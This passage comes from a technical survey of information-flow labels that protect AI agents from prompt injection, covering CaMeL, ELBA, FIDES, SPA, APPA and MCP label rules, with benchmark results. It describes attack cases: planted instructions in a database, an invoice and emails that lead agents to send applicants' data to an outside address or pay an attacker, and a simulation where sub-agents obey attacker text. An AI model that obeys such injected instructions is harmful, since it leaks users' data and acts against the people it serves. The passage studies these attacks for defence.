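The averages weight the four environments equally. Under the same policy checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the basic agent, but with the policy checks turned off for both. For deciding whether to deploy the system, the relevant comparison is 61 with 84.

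Travel is the exception, because many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. The basic agent can simply use these tools, while FIDES with GPT-4o often makes mistakes with its variables. Much of the remaining loss is deliberate, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. The researchers classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as depending on data the agent must see before it can choose its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

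FIDES is designed to hide any data that would raise the context label, but in the experiment it hid data only when the data's integrity label was stricter. The policies still checked who could read each message. The experiment did not measure how many more tasks an agent would finish if it also hid data with stricter sensitivity labels, as in the acknowledgement to Marco.

### CaMeL and later tests

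As of 2025, CaMeL had one of the better records among defences against prompt injection. In AgentDojo evaluations summarised in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it was substantially more secure than filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after that text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks.

Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 on AgentDojo's Slack environment. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks with its data-flow policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. These figures shouldn't be taken as typical of CaMeL, because many Slack tasks depend on data the agent reads along the way, which is unfavourable to a system that plans everything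 in advance.

Zhou and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, ELBA. In ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can restrict what a program may do, and the runtime refuses any program that fails the check. ELBA handles labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a "current label", its name for the context label, which rises as the program reads data, and checks it at each sink while the program runs.

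LIO also has a function, toLabeled, that runs part of a program in isolation with a separate current label. The result comes back sealed inside its label, and the outer program's label doesn't change. An ELBA agent can use this to have a sub-agent read a stranger's messages and draft a reply. The outer agent then passes the sealed draft to the sending tool, which checks the label against the recipient. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the sub-agent may call tools, though what it has already read restricts those calls. ELBA can therefore decide what to do next after seeing data, but it takes about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

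ELBA completed between 14 and 18 of the Slack tasks without policies and between 8 and 10 with them, roughly twice CaMeL's number. With only 21 tasks, this result is noisy. The gap was clearer in the 105 pairings with attacks present. Under the simplest attack and with policies on, ELBA completed 43 to 52 of the user's tasks and CaMeL completed 23 to 30. But Zhou and colleagues wrote a new style of policy for ELBA that relies on LIO's features, so some of the difference may come from the policies and not from how the systems carry labels.

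All four models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks in both systems, even with no policies, so testing with those attacks can no longer distinguish a system with sound labels from one with none. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case in ELBA. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, they replaced its entire prompt with that text, so that it carried out the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 425 to 621 of the 735 attacks failed, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 failed for every model, but the number of user tasks completed fell from 494–558 to 294–351. They did not run this test on CaMeL, but they expect that it would also stop the attacks, since its tool calls don't depend on the data.

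### Labels in tool requests and results

All of these designs keep labels inside one runtime. When data leaves that runtime, the sender must include the label in the same message, or the receiver must work it out again. Microsoft uses MCP's metadata field, `_meta`, to carry labels on both tool requests and results.

The labels can apply to parts of a message. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post a sentence about a forthcoming announcement to a Teams channel. The request as a whole has the label "untrusted, public", and the sentence has its own label, "trusted" and readable by two named users. So the decision to post came from a context that included untrusted text, while the sentence itself came from a trusted source. A policy needs both labels, but a client that keeps only a context label, such as Copilot CLI, can supply only the one for the whole request.

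A label on one part of a message also applies to everything nested inside it, and passes up to any enclosing part that has no label, so a server doesn't have to label every field of a long result. FIDES uses a similar convention, although in its AgentDojo tests labels went only one level deep, so a dictionary inside another dictionary got a single label.

Labels on requests are useful because the server can track how it uses each argument. A label-aware server can combine the labels it receives with those of any other source it uses, and return a more exact label than the client could infer. Most servers don't do this. Microsoft has published a gateway that sits in front of an ordinary server and adds labels, but someone has to configure it for each tool by describing the output format, writing a Python function that turns argument labels into result labels, and choosing or writing a policy.

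### Sub-agents

Agents usually delegate work in plain language, which has no natural place for a label. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator could call one agent that queried a database and another that sent email and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside address as well.

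The database agent and the orchestrator both behaved correctly, keeping the planted text inside variables so that neither one's privileged model saw it. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and the messaging agent received that sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model read the full request, including the attacker's instruction, and wrote a program that sent the applicants' details both to Julie and to the destination in that instruction. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded that the summary was untrusted, but that record was not passed to the messaging agent.

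The researchers ran this test without data-flow policies because they wanted to know whether an attacker could change the sequence of tool calls. They also argue that any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way if its agents are flexible enough to use all their tools on request.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. The parent agent writes its instructions in one and puts values derived from tools, with their security tags, in the other. The child's privileged model receives only the instructions and handles the values as variables. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Although the 0.2% rate is low, an attacker who understands the boundary between separate CaMeL agents can target it.

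ELBA uses types to control delegation. A sub-agent's program must have a type that fits where the parent called it, so the sub-agent runs under the same policy as the parent or a stricter one, and the parent cannot loosen that policy. This works because the parent and sub-agent run inside one Haskell program. Agents from different companies or on different machines would need to agree on a label format, as multi-CaMeL's agents do.

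### Files and persistent memory

Data may also pass from one run to the next through storage. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Tuesday's run starts with a clean context label, so if the agent's memory kept the account number without its label, nothing would mark it as untrusted. A private report stored without its label would likewise lose its protection.

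Their system, SPA, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what the value is. When a new request arrives, the planning model sees only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and SPA checks the labels through the entire plan before any tool runs. A stored value can return only through an explicit "retrieve" step, which restores its label:

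label of the retrieved value = join(stored label, label of the branch that retrieves it)

The branch label deals with implicit flows inside the plan. If a plan refreshes a public page only when a private file names a client, everything in that branch counts as private, and SPA rejects the plan if the page accepts only public data. It does so whether or not the file names a client, so the rejection doesn't reveal which is true. FIDES can't make this check in advance because it has no complete plan to examine. SPA also never sends a rejected plan back to the model for revision, since an attacker might exploit the repeated attempts.

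To test memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, using GPT-5.4 nano as the model:

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

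Hiding the stored values reduced retrieval only slightly. When an earlier request had saved the item that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Counting items that were never saved as failures lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%.

The attack rates are too low in every version to show that stored labels help. In two of the successful attacks in the last row, SPA had already rejected the plan, but AgentDojo still counted the attack as a success. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests delayed attacks like the one in the invoice example. The case for storing labels with the data therefore depends on the rule itself, which would mark Tuesday's account number as untrusted.

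The drawback is much clearer, since label checks stopped about 45% of runs in the multi-request test and about 53% in the single-request version. In the single-request version, the checks usually stopped a run for an integrity violation, in which a plan passed untrusted data from one tool to another that accepted only trusted input. Paying a genuine invoice requires the same flow as paying a forged one, because the account number comes from outside in both cases. A builder who wants only sensitivity labels might therefore lose far fewer tasks than these figures suggest, but neither SPA's tests nor FIDES's measured sensitivity labels on their own.

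## Choosing between an inferred and a self-asserted label

When a server declares one label for a tool's result and the runtime infers another, the safest simple rule for setting the effective label is to join the two:

effective label = join(inferred label, asserted label)

Under this rule a declaration can make a result more sensitive than the runtime had inferred, but never less.

Suppose an agent sends a secret file to a translation service. The inferred label of the translation is secret, and the effective label depends on the declaration as follows:

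| The service declares | Effective label | Effect of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified or confidential | Secret | None |
| Secret | Secret | None, since the labels agree |
| Top secret | Top secret | Raises the label |

A translation may be more sensitive than the original if, for example, the service used a top secret glossary of code names.

With levels, the join always equals one of the two labels. With reader sets it may equal neither. Suppose a reporting tool receives a draft budget that Alex and Sam may read, and adds salaries that Alex and Priya may read. The runtime infers {Alex, Sam} from the budget, and the tool declares {Alex, Priya} for the salaries:

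effective label = {Alex, Sam} ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex}

Sam is not allowed to see the salaries and Priya is not allowed to see the budget, so a report that combines the two can go only to Alex. Both labels apply, which makes the effective label stricter than either one. Any rule that picks one label and discards the other fails in this case, because the runtime's label alone would let Sam read the salaries and the tool's label alone would let Priya read the budget.

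For integrity, the restrictive value is "untrusted", so the effective label is "trusted" only if both the inferred and asserted labels are. Suppose an agent copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a file in a private GitHub repository and later reads the file back. GitHub's server labels the file "trusted", as it does all files in private repositories. The runtime recorded that it wrote the file from an untrusted context, so it infers "untrusted". The effective label is "untrusted", because the server can't establish that text from somewhere else is trustworthy.

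### Why a lower declaration can't win

A runtime that accepts a lower label on derived data declassifies that data, because people whom the old label excluded may now read it. Nobody with authority over the data has agreed to this. The translation service received the secret file to translate it, which doesn't give its operator the right to choose a wider audience.

The notation a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a. A sink check lets an item through only if the item's label ⊑ the sink's label. The no-write-down guarantee depends on the invariant that every item's label is at least as restrictive as the label of each source the item may derive from.

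1. Data fresh from a source carries the source's label, so the invariant holds at the start.
2. The inferred label of a derived item is the join of its inputs' labels, so it is at least as restrictive as all of them. Joining a declaration to it can only make it stricter, and the invariant still holds.
3. At a sink, source ⊑ item and item ⊑ sink, so source ⊑ sink. No data reaches a sink that is less restrictive than its source.

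Suppose the runtime accepts one declared label A in place of an inferred label I, where A is not at least as restrictive as I. Then at least one of the item's sources has a label s that A does not cover (s ⋢ A). If A covered every source, it would also cover I, because I is the least restrictive label that covers them all. A sink labelled A accepts the item, since A ⊑ A. Data labelled s has then reached a sink that does not restrict it enough, which is a write-down.

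In the translation example, I is secret, A is confidential, and the sink could be any confidential folder. A single exception is enough, and anything the agent computes from the translation alone will carry the wrong label too.

The proof shows that the guarantee is lost, not that every lower declaration leaks information. If the service had returned only "file received", the lower label would have done no harm. But a guarantee has to hold without anyone inspecting the contents, and the runtime can't distinguish a harmless response from a leak by their labels.

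### Why a higher declaration has to count

The proof assumes that data is labeled correctly when it enters the system. The runtime can't infer that label for data a tool adds, so if it discarded a server's stricter label, the proof would fail at its first step. For example, a search of GitHub issues for "login bug" has a harmless query, but the results may come from private repositories, and only GitHub's server can report that.

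The server's developers can get the label wrong too. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a change that a GitHub developer proposed in May 2026, labels search results that span several repositories. The first version labeled the entire result public if any matching repository was public, even if others were private. The change's tests checked for this outcome and passed. An automated review by Copilot raised three other problems. A human colleague then pointed out that a reader of the result must be allowed to read every private repository in it, and the developer reversed the rule before merging the change the next day.

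A companion change by gokhanarkan labelled the results of repository searches "public" even when they included private repositories, on the grounds that the person searching could already see them. But one person's permission to see a repository does not make it public. GitHub's later code uses the corrected rule for both kinds of search.

The terminology probably contributed to the error. The original proposal called its rule the "join", and the correction called the right rule the "meet". Security papers differ on which end of the lattice is the top, so the same intersection of reader sets is a join in some and a meet in others. Whichever name is used, a builder can check the rule by testing that a result combining public and private data is labeled private.

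Joining the inferred and asserted labels would not have caught GitHub's mistake. The inferred label was public because the query was public, and the faulty declaration was also public. The declaration is the only information the join has about data that a tool adds. A builder who wants to check the declaration needs another source, such as a separate request for each repository's visibility setting, and can include that label in the join.

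GitHub's server also omits the label if it fails to look up a repository's visibility. The runtime then has no declaration to join and must use its default for unlabelled data.

### How the join changes the error rates

The join labels fewer private results "public" but more public results "private". In an invented example, an agent's tools return 1,000 results, of which 200 are private and 800 are public. Declarations label 10% of the private results "public" and 4% of the public results "private". Inference labels 5% of the private results "public" and 20% of the public results "private", the latter because it treats every argument as something that may flow into the result.

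Assume also that the two kinds of label go wrong independently. The join misses a private result only if both labels miss it, and overstates a public result if either label does:

chance of missing private data = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

chance of overstating public data = 1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.232

| Effective label | Private results labelled public (of 200) | Public results labelled private (of 800) |
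|---|---|---|
| Declared label only | 20 | 32 |
| Inferred label only | 10 | 160 |
| Join of both | 1 | 186 |
| Less restrictive of the two | 29 | 6 |

Compared with believing declarations, the join prevents 19 dangerous errors and adds about 154 inconvenient ones. If the same share of each kind would have reached a public sink, the join is worth having when a leak is more than about eight times as bad as a needless block. Compared with inference alone, the join prevents nine dangerous errors and adds about 26 inconvenient ones, which lowers the threshold to about three times as bad. Most organisations would accept either trade-off for salaries or passwords, but they might not for less sensitive data such as the office lunch menu.

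This calculation assumes that inference and tool authors make errors independently, which they may not. Suppose the ten private results that inference misses all contain data the tool added from its own store. The join misses only one of them if authors label such data as carefully as everything else, but it misses five if they get half of those labels wrong, and all ten if they get every label wrong. It never misses more than the better of its two inputs does. Even if a dishonest server declares everything public, the join catches 190 of the 200 private results, whereas a runtime that used only the server's labels would catch none.

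The number of public results that the join overstates depends less on the assumption, ranging from 160 to 192 across all possible correlations. A builder can therefore expect most of the extra blocking whatever the correlation, but the extra protection depends on how much the causes of the two kinds of error differ.

### SEP-1913 and sensitivity that only rises

SEP-1913, the draft MCP extension on trust and sensitivity, applies a similar one-way rule to a whole session. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it, and according to Model Context Protocol it responds to gaps the two companies found when running MCP in production. Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists annotations that a server could attach to each result: sensitiveHint, privateHint, openWorldHint, maliciousActivityHint and an attribution. Individual items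 in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits, could have their own annotations, and so could requests.

Model Context Protocol (2026) describes three rules for combining labels. Sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall. Yes-or-no hints combine by union, so once any result sets a hint to true, it stays true for the rest of the session. Attributions accumulate, which leaves a record of where the data came from.

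Union is the right rule for these hints because "true" is the warning value in each of them. It would be wrong for a hint like readOnlyHint, where "true" indicates safety, because a single harmless tool would make the whole session look harmless. Anyone who adds a hint to such a scheme has to check whether "true" or "false" is the cautious value.

A rule that session sensitivity never falls gives less protection than a join on each result. The rule stops a later "public" result from cancelling an earlier "private" one, but it doesn't correct a false "public" label on the first result of a session. It also doesn't help if private data reached the tool by a route the session didn't record, such as through another agent.

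The word "session" also needs a definition. In Morrow's summary, the sensitivity markers persist across agent sessions, while in the 2026 description sensitivity rises within one session. An ordinary MCP session connects a client to a single server, but an agent's context mixes results from many. According to a separate Model Context Protocol proposal to remove sessions from the protocol, the specification is imprecise about what belongs to a session. The safest reading is that the rule applies to everything the agent has read, including anything it kept from earlier runs. Only the client can apply it that way, because no server has access to the other servers' results.

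SEP-1913 was still a draft in July 2026. Under the Model Context Protocol process, a sponsor moves a draft into review and the core maintainers decide whether to accept it. It becomes final only when the specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test are complete. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the contributor kapil8811 proposed a Python implementation with modules for enforcing policies and propagating annotations, but the proposal was still open in April 2026. For now, builders can apply the rules in their own systems but can't expect off-the-shelf clients to follow them.

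### Microsoft Agent Framework's order of precedence

Microsoft's Agent Framework ranks labels instead of joining them. For each result, its middleware uses the first of these that it finds:

1. the label on the individual item,
2. the integrity label that the tool declares for all its output, called source_integrity,
3. the joined labels of the tool's inputs.

The system therefore infers a label only when the tool has not declared one. A blog post by Microsoft (2026) describes two rules: items that a tool returns keep their own labels, and a tool that consumes labelled content passes on the most restrictive of its input labels. Many tools both consume labelled content and return labelled items, so the two rules can conflict. Under the ranking, the item's own label then takes priority.

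Microsoft's reason for ranking a declaration above the inputs is that some tools fetch new data. A web search for a phrase that the user typed has trusted input, but the pages it returns are untrusted, and the input labels alone would give the wrong answer. This is a good argument for listening to the tool. It doesn't settle whether the tool should be able to lower a label, because in this example a join gives the same answer as the ranking. The two rules differ only in cases like the last two here:

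| Tool call | Input | Tool declares | Ranking gives | Join gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the user's phrase | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Fetch a customer record using an address from a stranger's email | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Summarise a stranger's email with a mislabelled tool | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

The customer record is the best case for the ranking. The company's own staff wrote the record, so it is unlikely to contain the stranger's instructions, yet the join marks it as untrusted. The stranger did have some influence, by choosing which record the agent opened. But the mislabelled summary has the same labels, and under the ranking, the stranger's text in it is treated as trusted. Microsoft advises developers to declare `source_integrity` on tools that fetch data and to leave it off tools that transform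 labelled inputs. Safety in these cases therefore depends on each developer knowing which kind of tool they have written, which is harder when a tool both fetches and transforms data.

Sensitivity raises the same difficulty. Suppose a private memo names a takeover target, and the agent looks up that company's share price. The price is public, so the server correctly labels it "public". But the choice of company is private, and if the agent posts the price in a public channel, it gives readers a strong hint about the memo. The server's label is wrong for the fact that this agent asked for the price.

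### When the ranking makes a difference

In the simplest configuration, a wrongly lowered label has little effect because the model reads every result directly and the context label can't fall. If the agent read the memo before looking up the share price, its context stays private and the framework will block the public post, however the price is labeled. The low label matters more when a result can reach a sink without the context that produced it.

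Hidden data is one such route. The framework normally hides untrusted results from the main model, so a stranger's confidential email may sit in a variable while the main context is still labeled public. A tool might then process that variable directly and label its output "trusted, public". Under the ranking, the output would enter the main context without raising the context label, and the agent might post it publicly. Under the join, the output would keep the variable's label.

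Storing an item with a self-asserted label can also lead to a leak. If an agent labels the share price "public" and saves it, a run on the next day starts with a clean context, reads the item as public and may publish it. The same can happen if the agent passes the item and its label to a second agent that hasn't read the memo.

The ranking may also matter more as the framework develops. Microsoft notes that an untrusted item taints the rest of a run unless the developer explicitly drops it. The company is considering labels that cover separate messages, or that decay when the runtime condenses the history. Either change would reduce needless blocking by relying less on the context label and more on the labels on individual items.

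A builder who wants the stricter rule could use the framework's exposed `combine_labels` function to combine the declared and inferred labels before a result enters the context. The builder could then use the declared label alone only for fetching tools whose operators have authority over the data.

### Partly labelled data in APPA

A join needs two labels, and many tools supply none. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that can postpone the decision. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) checks tool calls on their way from the agent to the tools. Whoever deploys it can write a contract for each tool, stating among other things the label that the tool's results will contribute. If a tool has no contract, APPA doesn't guess that its results are public or private. It keeps a partial label with two parts:

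partial label = (label established so far, set of sources whose labels are unknown)

When data combines, the established labels join and the sets of unknown sources merge. The agent can keep reading and calculating with the unlabelled data. APPA runs a "cast" only when a sink check depends on a missing label. A cast is a function that the deployer has registered to determine the label, for example by looking up an access list or running a classifier.

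Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. Suppose the established label is {Alex, Priya}, the agent wants to send Priya a message that draws on an unlabelled note, and the ceiling for the cast is {Alex, Priya, Marco}:

| The cast returns | Resulting label | Message to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| {Alex, Priya, Marco} | {Alex, Priya} | Allowed |
| {Alex, Marco} | {Alex} | Blocked |
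| Everyone | None: above the ceiling | Blocked |
| No answer | None | Blocked |

So a cast can never make the established label more permissive, and an unanswered question blocks the send. This avoids the leaks that forgotten labels could cause if the default were "public". Unlike a default of "private", it also doesn't restrict the agent until the label matters, and it gives the runtime a chance to find out the real label.

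The ceiling limits the damage from a bad cast but doesn't make the cast correct. If the note was for Alex alone and the cast returned {Alex, Priya}, the message would go out, although a complete set of labels would have stopped it. Kravchenko and colleagues' proof that partial labels are as safe as complete ones assumes that every cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one, which a classifier reading the note's text can't guarantee.

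APPA also shows that the timing of a join can matter as much as the rule. One of the tools in its tests, share_legal_packet, reads a confidential finance document and emails it in a single call. If the context is public beforehand, a check against the context label alone lets the call proceed, and a "confidential" label on the result arrives after the email has gone. APPA therefore joins the label in the tool's contract to the context label before the call:

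label to check = join(context label, label the tool is expected to add)

APPA checks the actual result again before the agent reads it. A runtime that relies on labels attached to results needs something similar for any tool that both reads and sends, so the tool has to declare part of its label in advance. APPA treats such declarations as part of its trusted computing base, so a declaration that understates what a tool reads would defeat the first check.

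### When a false high label blocks work

A rule that accepts a server's own label whenever it is higher than the inferred one lets any server obstruct the agent. For example, a weather service that labels its forecasts "top secret", whether through malice or a template error, can stop the agent from posting publicly for the rest of the run.

With reader sets, even an accurate label can obstruct the agent. Any stranger can email Alex alone, as Marco did with his question, and Alex's agent then needs approval to write to Priya.

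This does real harm, but unlike a leak, people notice it and can undo it. A hostile server could also disrupt the agent by returning errors, but the label does more harm because it persists and blocks work unrelated to the server. The runtime should therefore record which source raised the context label and show that source when it blocks a call. SEP-1913's accumulated attributions would provide such a record. An administrator can then remove the server or set a policy that its forecasts are public. This leaves the decision to someone entitled to make it, rather than letting the runtime ignore high labels that look implausible.

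### When the source knows that its output is harmless

A harder objection is that the join discards accurate information from the service. A service that counts the rows in a private customer file returns only a number and truthfully labels it "public", but under the join that label has no more effect than a false one.

The answer is to require authority as well as knowledge. A digital signature on the label "public" would establish that the counting service issued it. It would not establish that the owner of the customer file had agreed to publish the count. The owner could give that agreement beforehand, for example in a rule that lets this service release row counts from this file. The service's declaration then tells the runtime that the rule may apply, and the owner's rule is what lowers the label:

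effective label = join(inferred label, asserted label), unless an authorised release applies

When data from several owners has been mixed, one owner cannot consent on behalf of the others. The budget's owner could agree to let Priya see the budget, and she could then read the report on budgets and salaries because she may already read the salaries. But the budget's owner could not let Sam see the salaries.

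The model can't supply the authority either. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that if an agent can do something at a user's request, it can also do it through the model's mistake or a prompt injection. That would include lowering a label.

Tests of APPA give some idea of how much work depends on having a proper way to handle exceptions. When APPA blocks a call, it can offer remedies that include asking a registered authority to approve that exact call, passing the data through an approved transformation, or doing the risky reading in a separate branch of the run. An approval covers one call and leaves the context label unchanged. Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. The agent completed 88% of its attempts with all remedies available, 56.5% without the separate branches, and 35% without the plans that tell it how to resolve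 a block. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

The size of those differences is partly due to the tasks, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms. Their comparison with Microsoft's framework is less useful for choosing a precedence rule. Across three models, APPA completed 87% to 91% of attempts and let no attacks through, while two configurations of Microsoft's framework completed 36% to 46% and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. But the gap mostly reflects the policies they wrote for Microsoft's framework, which did not express several of the rules that the tasks tested, such as exact recipients and required approvals.

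A builder who adopts the join should store the inferred and asserted labels separately, alongside the effective one. If a server often asserts a lower label than the inferred one, this points to either a server that needs investigating or a harmless kind of output for which the data's owner could write a release rule. A runtime that keeps only the effective label loses the evidence needed to tell which.

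## Keeping inferred labels from spreading too far

Because a context label never becomes less restrictive, reading one private file early in a run can stop an agent from taking any public action afterwards, even if the file is irrelevant to the agent's later work. This problem, called label creep, was known in ordinary programs long before anyone built agents.

### One private read in a ten-step run

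Suppose Alex maintains an open-source program and gives an agent a list of chores. The third chore is to read a private email in which a customer describes a crash. Each label is a sensitivity level, and the agent's context starts out labeled public.

| Step | Call | Context label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public issues | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the public documentation | Public | Allowed |
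| 3 | Read the customer's private email | Rises to private | Allowed |
| 4 | Search the web for an error message from a public issue | Private | Blocked, though harmless |
| 5 | Read a source file from the local copy of the program | Private | Allowed |
| 6 | Ask a stranger on a public issue which version they use | Private | Blocked, though harmless |
| 7 | Save notes on the customer's crash in a private folder | Private | Allowed |
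| 8 | Propose a spelling correction to the public documentation | Private | Blocked, though harmless |
| 9 | Describe the crash in the team's private channel | Private | Allowed |
| 10 | Post a public report of the crash that names the customer | Private | Blocked, and a real leak |

The label check blocks four calls, three of them harmless. It can't distinguish the spelling correction from the post that names the customer, because both come from a private context and go to a public place.

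Much of the damage comes from opening the email early. In a ten-step run, a private read at step k labels 11 − k calls private, counting the read itself. Here the agent opens the email at step 3, so eight calls are labeled private. If it did steps 4, 5, 6 and 8 before opening the email, the email would be the seventh call, only four calls would be labeled private, and the check would block only the real leak.

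### How the network of agents affects label creep

Splitting the work between agents can also help. If one agent handles Alex's email and another handles the public issues, the issues agent's context stays public as long as the email agent sends it nothing. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a simulation to find out how much creep such arrangements can avoid without lowering any labels.

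The simulation represented each task as a random graph in which every node is a tool call and every arrow means one call needs another's output. Most experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls, with an average of about 18 arrows per task. The simulation gave each call to one agent, marked some calls as sensitive, and ran the calls in many of the orders that the arrows allow. An agent's label became high, and stayed high, once the agent made a sensitive call or received a message from an agent whose label was high.

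The agents could communicate only along the links of their network. In a mesh, every agent is linked to every other. In a ring, each has two neighbours. In a star, all messages pass through an orchestrator, and in a hierarchy they pass through managers and a supervisor. The researchers also tested five random networks and an ideal network for each task, with exactly the links that task required.

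Their measure of lost usefulness was the share of calls with a high label:

utility loss = calls that introduce a high label or run under one ÷ all calls

For Alex's agent this is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. Subtracting the loss in the ideal network gives the excess loss, which is the part due to the network rather than the task.

With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess was about five percentage points for the star, four for the hierarchy and three for the ring. The mesh matched the ideal network. Sparse networks do worse because messages travel through agents that don't need them, and each of those agents picks up the label. An orchestrator is especially exposed because every result passes through it, and orchestrator designs are common.

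Across nine networks, the Spearman correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. This measure compares rankings, so it shows that denser networks almost always lost less utility, but not how much less. The differences were modest, at three to five points.

A denser network also takes more work to monitor, because someone has to watch every link. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190. Adding agents reduced the utility loss, since each has its own context, but it also added links. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network could come close to a mesh, and they give the example of one with 70% fewer links in expectation. That reduction looks optimistic for small systems, because the network generated with those settings in the five-agent experiment happened to have only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

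The most practical finding is that confining sensitive tools to a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, lowered the utility loss in every network compared with scattering them at random. The poorer networks' excess loss relative to the ideal network rose, but only because the ideal network improved more than they did.

None of this eliminated label creep, because even the ideal network has to deliver a sensitive result to the calls that depend on it, and an agent that receives that result keeps the high label for its later calls. The researchers conclude that designers will also need declassification.

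The simulation contains no language model, so it can't show how many tasks would fail. It counts calls with a high label, whether or not a policy would block them. By that measure Alex's agent loses 80% of its calls, although the check blocks only 40%, and only 30% are harmless calls that it should have allowed. A real model might choose a better order for its calls or repeat a blocked call until it runs out of time. It might also misunderstand a message from another agent, which would make a system of 20 agents less attractive than it looks here. The simulation also assumes that no label passes when control moves between agents whose calls don't depend on each other. In a real system, the choice of which agent acts next may depend on private data, so the results may understate label creep under a policy that covers implicit flows.

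### Planning around the labels

The remaining remedies change what happens inside an agent. Some keep the conservative join but show the model less, so there are fewer labels to join. If they hide something the model needed, the agent does worse work, but the text it writes still has a label that covers everything the model read to write it. Others let the model read everything and replace the join with an estimate of which inputs affected the output. If that estimate is wrong, private text can leave the agent with a public label.

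The most cautious approach is to plan so that the model reads restricted data late or not at all. FIDES already hides some tool results in variables, but its planning model doesn't know the security policy and may open a variable needlessly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to fix this. It works as follows:

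1. Each tool's description states the policy for that tool, and the model can see the current context label.
2. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
3. If it still needs the contents, it can open the variable and accept the stricter context label, or ask the user to endorse the data as trusted.
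4. The runtime checks every call exactly as before.

Endorsement is useful when one document leads to many actions. If an email from outside lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. When the agent only needs to show the user some text, it can open the variable without asking, because no later call will need a trusted context.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on the AgentDojo benchmark. They measured the share of tasks completed without any human approval, and the total number of approvals in the tasks that succeeded. The basic agent in this table has a plain context label and the same policy checks:

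| Model | Completed without approval: basic agent | FIDES | Prudentia | Approvals: FIDES | Approvals: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The benefit depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o, from 2024, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES, while GPT-5, from August 2025, did almost 16 percentage points better. With unlimited approvals, GPT-5 completed about the same share of tasks under both (80.0% and 78.9%), so better planning mainly reduced its need to ask for approval. These results don't cover newer models, which may benefit even more.

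The approval counts leave out failed tasks. FIDES with GPT-4o had a low count partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks, even with no limit on approvals. Prudentia was also more expensive to run, at about 1.9 to 2.5 times the cost of FIDES per task with GPT-4o, depending on the environment.

On WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and let no attacks through. The tasks were easy for Prudentia because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and never had to open the hidden text.

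Planning preserves the guarantees of taint tracking because the runtime enforces the same rules whatever the model plans. Endorsement weakens them, because if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, all ten calls will treat it as trusted. The experiments don't show how often people would make that mistake, since they measured approvals on tasks without attacks, under the assumption that a person would approve every call a successful task needed.

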